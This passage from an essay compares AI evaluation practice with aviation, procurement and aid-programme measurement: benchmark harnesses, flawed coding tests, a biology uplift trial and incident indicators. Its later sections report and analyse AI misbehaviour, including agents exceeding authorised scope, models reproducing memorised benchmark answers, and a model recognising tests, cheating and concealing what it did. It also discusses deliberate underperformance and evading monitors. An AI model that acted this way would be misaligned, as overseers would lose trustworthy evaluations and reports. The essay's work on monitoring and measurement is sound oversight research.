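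Many news reports then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely published comparison, which TNW had also printed, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, so the comparison exaggerated a real improvement.

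The human score depends on the definition too. ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, while OpenAI estimates the average tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both could be true, because at least one person may have solved each game even if most people did not play efficiently. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it, which excludes the people who gave up.

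Two safety figures can also look inconsistent because the conditions or definitions behind them differ. OpenAI reported a 56% attack rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, it reported that the model had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in an evaluation based on the same incident, run without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. The figures may come from different tests, or from different ways of counting the results of the same test.

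Defence procurement has a standard way to record the conditions in which a technology has worked. The US Department of Defense uses technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that NASA developed. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a relevant environment, one that reproduces the important conditions of real use, and at level 7 it works in an operational environment such as an aircraft. Reviewers therefore have to establish both that a technology worked and where it did so. For many years, US rules have generally required a major weapons programme to reach the equivalent of level 6 before full development.

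ARC Prize will now report results for both harnesses and label each one. AI developers could easily adopt such labels. A developer's scale might have three levels: the model alone, the model with the tools in the company's products, and the model with the best tools anyone has built for it. The shared Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the third level matters most for a danger threshold.

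Procurement reviewers worry that something that works in the laboratory will fail in the field, but testers of dangerous capabilities should worry about the opposite error, which is more likely in their case. A model that fails in their harness may succeed in someone else's. The conditions of use also keep changing after release, because users build new tools. When ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness that let it run code, the model wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs for the games. A readiness level for a dangerous capability would therefore need regular review even if the model stayed the same.

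### Faulty instruments

A test can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks based on reported problems in 12 open-source projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to check it, and the fix has to pass all of them. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks for flaws, with three reviewing each task.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% still had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a function name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description.

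The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set. The other 362 tasks may also have flaws, especially tests that accept wrong answers, but an audit of failures wouldn't find those.

If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. In that case, if a developer had set an alert threshold at 85%, no model could have reached it by solving the tasks honestly.

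A model can get past that ceiling if it has seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all seen some of the tasks in training and could reproduce their original fixes or exact details. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. A gain of six points on this test therefore means very little, although this doesn't prove that the improvement came from memory.

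OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar problems there. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, of which AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken and human engineers judged 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

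Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% from them, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have lax tests that accept an incomplete fix. On the others it passed, the model may have guessed what the tests required or found the answer somewhere.

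These mistakes matter for safety because OpenAI uses such results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Overly strict tests make a model look less capable than it is, while lax tests and memorised answers make it look more capable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes guidance for governments, airlines and airports that covers how to maintain indicators. Its *Safety Management Manual* (2018) recommends that each indicator's definition include who collects, validates and acts on the data, and that indicators be reviewed periodically. One reason to drop an indicator is that it always reads 0% or 100% and so gives managers no information.

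AI developers could easily adopt the practice of naming someone responsible for each test. The rule about 0% and 100% would have applied too late to help with either coding test, because scores were still rising when the audits found the flaws. Calibration, in which a laboratory checks an instrument against a sample with a known value, is a better precedent. For a coding test, several engineers could solve each task from the description alone. The task's grading tests should accept all of their correct solutions and reject versions with deliberate mistakes.

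This would be expensive, though OpenAI points out that AI models now make such checks cheaper. Its agents were more lenient than the engineers, who judged about 7% more of the full set to be broken. A developer that relied only on its own models to check its tests would also have to trust the models it was trying to assess.

### Baselines and attribution

Even an accurate test of a model doesn't measure how much the model helps someone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked on its devices.

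The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. They used a type of virus common in gene therapy.

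| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real one. If access to models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a large increase.

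There were some signs that the models helped. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, grew cells about six days sooner and got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

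The control group mattered most for growing cells. Among novices, 69% of those using AI models succeeded, compared with 55% of those using only the internet, so at most a small part of the success was due to the models. Without the control group, the 69% would have looked like alarming evidence that AI can teach laboratory skills. The quoted results of Anthropic's CB-2 exercise use graders' estimates in place of a control group.

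The trial also shows that changing a criterion late can be legitimate. After the laboratory work had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original, because the materials they had supplied made the original amount hard for participants to produce. They made the change before they knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new level to favour one result. A developer could similarly have someone who hasn't seen the model's score make any change to a test cut-off.

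Evaluators of aid programmes also struggle to establish what would have happened anyway. They often arrive after a programme has begun and find that nobody measured conditions at the start. They then have to reconstruct those conditions from old records or people's memories, or compare the villages in the programme with others that may already have been different. A better design is to choose by lottery which villages join first, so that those still waiting can serve as the control group.

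Random assignment works for studying AI in a laboratory, as the trial shows. It works less well for measuring the effects of a release, because a new model usually becomes available to everyone at about the same time. A developer could release a model to randomly chosen customers first and compare them with the rest. This would help to measure effects on ordinary work, but it would reveal almost nothing about attacks because they are too rare.

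Some baselines are easier to reconstruct in AI than in other programmes. A developer that keeps an old model can test it again years later, whereas nobody can go back and count the children who were in school in 2008. Baselines that involve human participants are harder to recreate. To approximate OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021, researchers have to block AI even in search engines, and four people in the trial's internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Participants will also bring more experience with AI to each new trial.

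The pace of model releases is a bigger obstacle. GPT-5 became available to participants in the seventh week of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the treatment changed while the researchers were measuring it. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate for worst-case risk from the most advanced models. Their finding is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have large effects when novices used them, but it is weak evidence about late-2026 models.

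### Rare outcomes

Plane crashes are too rare to show from year to year whether an airline is getting safer. ICAO warns that a year without an accident can create false confidence when a system is close to having one. It therefore recommends also counting minor events that can lead to accidents. For example, to monitor the risk of aircraft running off the runway, an airport could count unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft comes in to land at the wrong speed or angle.

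These counts are large enough to support targets and alert thresholds. In one of ICAO's examples, 100 aircraft leave the runway per million movements in 2018. The objective is to halve that rate by 2022, with intermediate targets of fewer than 78, 64 and 55.

ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* explains how to set the alert thresholds from past results. Suppose the yearly rates from 2012 to 2015 were 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The average is 3. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rates usually vary, is the square root of the average squared distance from 3:

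√[(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) / 4] = 0.5

The three alert levels for 2016 are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, or 3.5, 4 and 4.5. A rate of 4.2 would cross the second level and give managers a reason to investigate, even without a serious accident. Tanzania's aviation regulator, TCAA, uses the same formula in a model chart for airlines, with a target such as a 5% improvement in the yearly average. An indicator can therefore have a target below its current average and alert levels above it.

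This method detects a change from the past but doesn't establish that the past was safe. It also sets higher alert levels for an airline with an erratic record, so the airline's rate can rise further above its average before anyone has to act. If the four rates had been 5, 1, 5 and 1, the average would still be 3 but the standard deviation would be 2, so the alert levels would be 5, 7 and 9. ICAO cautions that such levels work best for technical systems with plenty of data, such as engines, and less well when people are a large part of the system.

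A type of AI incident could serve the same purpose as unstabilised approaches in aviation if it happens fairly often, could plausibly lead to severe harm, and is easy to detect and express as a rate. The table lists four candidates.

| Minor event | Severe harm it could precede | Rate | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent goes beyond its authorised scope | An attack on outside systems | Per 100,000 agent tasks | Better or worse monitoring |
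| An agent hides or misreports what it did | Sabotage of research or safety work | Per 1,000 tasks that people review closely | Models that get better at hiding |
| A user gets past the filters and obtains harmful help | A weapons attack or a major cyberattack | Per million conversations | How hard the developer looks for successful attempts |
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a system near the weights | Theft of the model | Per month | Attackers whom nobody detects |

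The first indicator, small breaches of scope by AI agents, is probably the best. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported such breaches, agents run often enough to produce useful numbers, and it is easy to see how a small breach could lead to a large one.

Incidents need to be expressed as a rate because the use of agents is growing. ICAO gives an example in which an air traffic control unit records three altitude errors in July and six in August. It supposes that flights doubled in August and concludes that the error rate fell, but the rate would actually have stayed the same. It would have fallen if flights had tripled. Similarly, the 80 incidents in the Californian lawsuit against OpenAI are hard to interpret without knowing how much its agents were running.

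Developers also need to know how many incidents their monitors miss. Suppose a company's agents go beyond their scope 7.5 times per 100,000 tasks and its monitor catches 40% of these events, so the company records 3. With a new monitor that catches 80%, it would record 6. That would cross all three alert levels above, although the agents' behaviour hadn't changed. If the company regularly plants incidents to measure the catch rate, it can divide the recorded number by that rate and get 7.5 both times. OpenAI's staged escape attempts could be used to estimate the catch rate.

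Nobody can yet check how well minor AI incidents predict catastrophes. Aviation has decades of records of both minor incidents and crashes, so analysts can test whether one predicts the other. AI has had no catastrophe of the kind the frameworks describe. Minor AI incidents are still worth counting, because each reveals a weakness the developer can fix. But a low rate of agents exceeding their scope wouldn't show that a biological attack was unlikely, since such an attack could happen without any agent misbehaving.

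### Gaming in other programmes

People also game measurements in older programmes, which have better-established methods. From 2000, the vaccine alliance GAVI paid poor countries $20 for each additional child who received three doses of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In a 2008 paper in *The Lancet*, Stephen Lim and colleagues compared official figures with household surveys. The official figures showed that countries in the scheme had vaccinated nearly 14 million additional children by 2006, while the surveys suggested about 7.4 million. Some of the gap may have come from poor records rather than deliberate inflation, but the payments gave countries little reason to correct a figure that was too high.

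ICAO recognises similar dangers in aviation. If managers set a maximum number of incident reports, staff may stop reporting, and if they set a minimum, staff may report trivial matters to reach it. ICAO therefore advises tracking some indicators without setting a target, which is also good advice for AI incidents.

The household surveys worked because someone outside the payment scheme collected the data. Outside evaluators could do this for AI, but they need more independence than they usually have. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions and access to its raw reasoning, which made the evaluation more thorough. But OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation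 as robust formal oversight.

### Tests that become useless within months

The number of aircraft that run off the runway per million movements will mean much the same in 2036 as it does now, but AI tests rarely stay useful for that long. On ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, Astra already scores so close to 100% that the test can't measure further improvement. METR's software tasks have a similar limit, since METR considers an estimate of 270 hours far outside the range they can measure reliably.

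A company should set a threshold well before a model reaches it, but by the time a model comes close, the test behind the threshold may no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

Statisticians who track prices have a partial remedy. The products on sale change over time, so statisticians regularly update the basket of goods behind a price index. They price the old and new baskets in the same period and use the overlap to join the two series. AI developers could likewise run an old test and its replacement on the same models. But the overlap is useful only if those models score in the middle range on both tests. When scores jump from 7.8% to 62.7% between two models, there may be only one such model, or none.

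Developers can make this easier by starting early. They could set an alert threshold for the test itself, such as a best score of 70%, at which they must start building its replacement. They could also keep some tasks private, as OpenAI recommends after its audits, so that the answers don't end up in training data. Together, these measures might give a developer a usable test when a model approaches a capability threshold, though neither would make a test last for decades.

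### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Such a model's good behaviour during a test may not predict what it will do when it believes the consequences are real. It could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities.

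Drug trials use blinding, in which patients don't know whether they have received the drug or a placebo. Testers can try something similar by building tests from records of real use, so that a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. This gets harder as models improve, because a model may detect small inconsistencies that the testers overlooked. A test based on a famous incident is especially easy to recognise. A future model's training data could include accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, which would make a perfect score on a simulation of it less reassuring.

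Car regulation provides a closer precedent. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor models in real work and compare their behaviour with the test results. This approach is limited for severe risks, because a developer can't release a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Investigators could also look for Volkswagen's software in the code, because engineers had written it deliberately. A language model may recognise a test without anyone having programmed it to, so there may be no single piece of code to find.

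A fall in observed misbehaviour can be a reason for more concern about AI models. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed its misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave. A fall in an airline's unstabilised approaches doesn't raise this suspicion. METR thinks that traditional pre-release tests can't determine which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.
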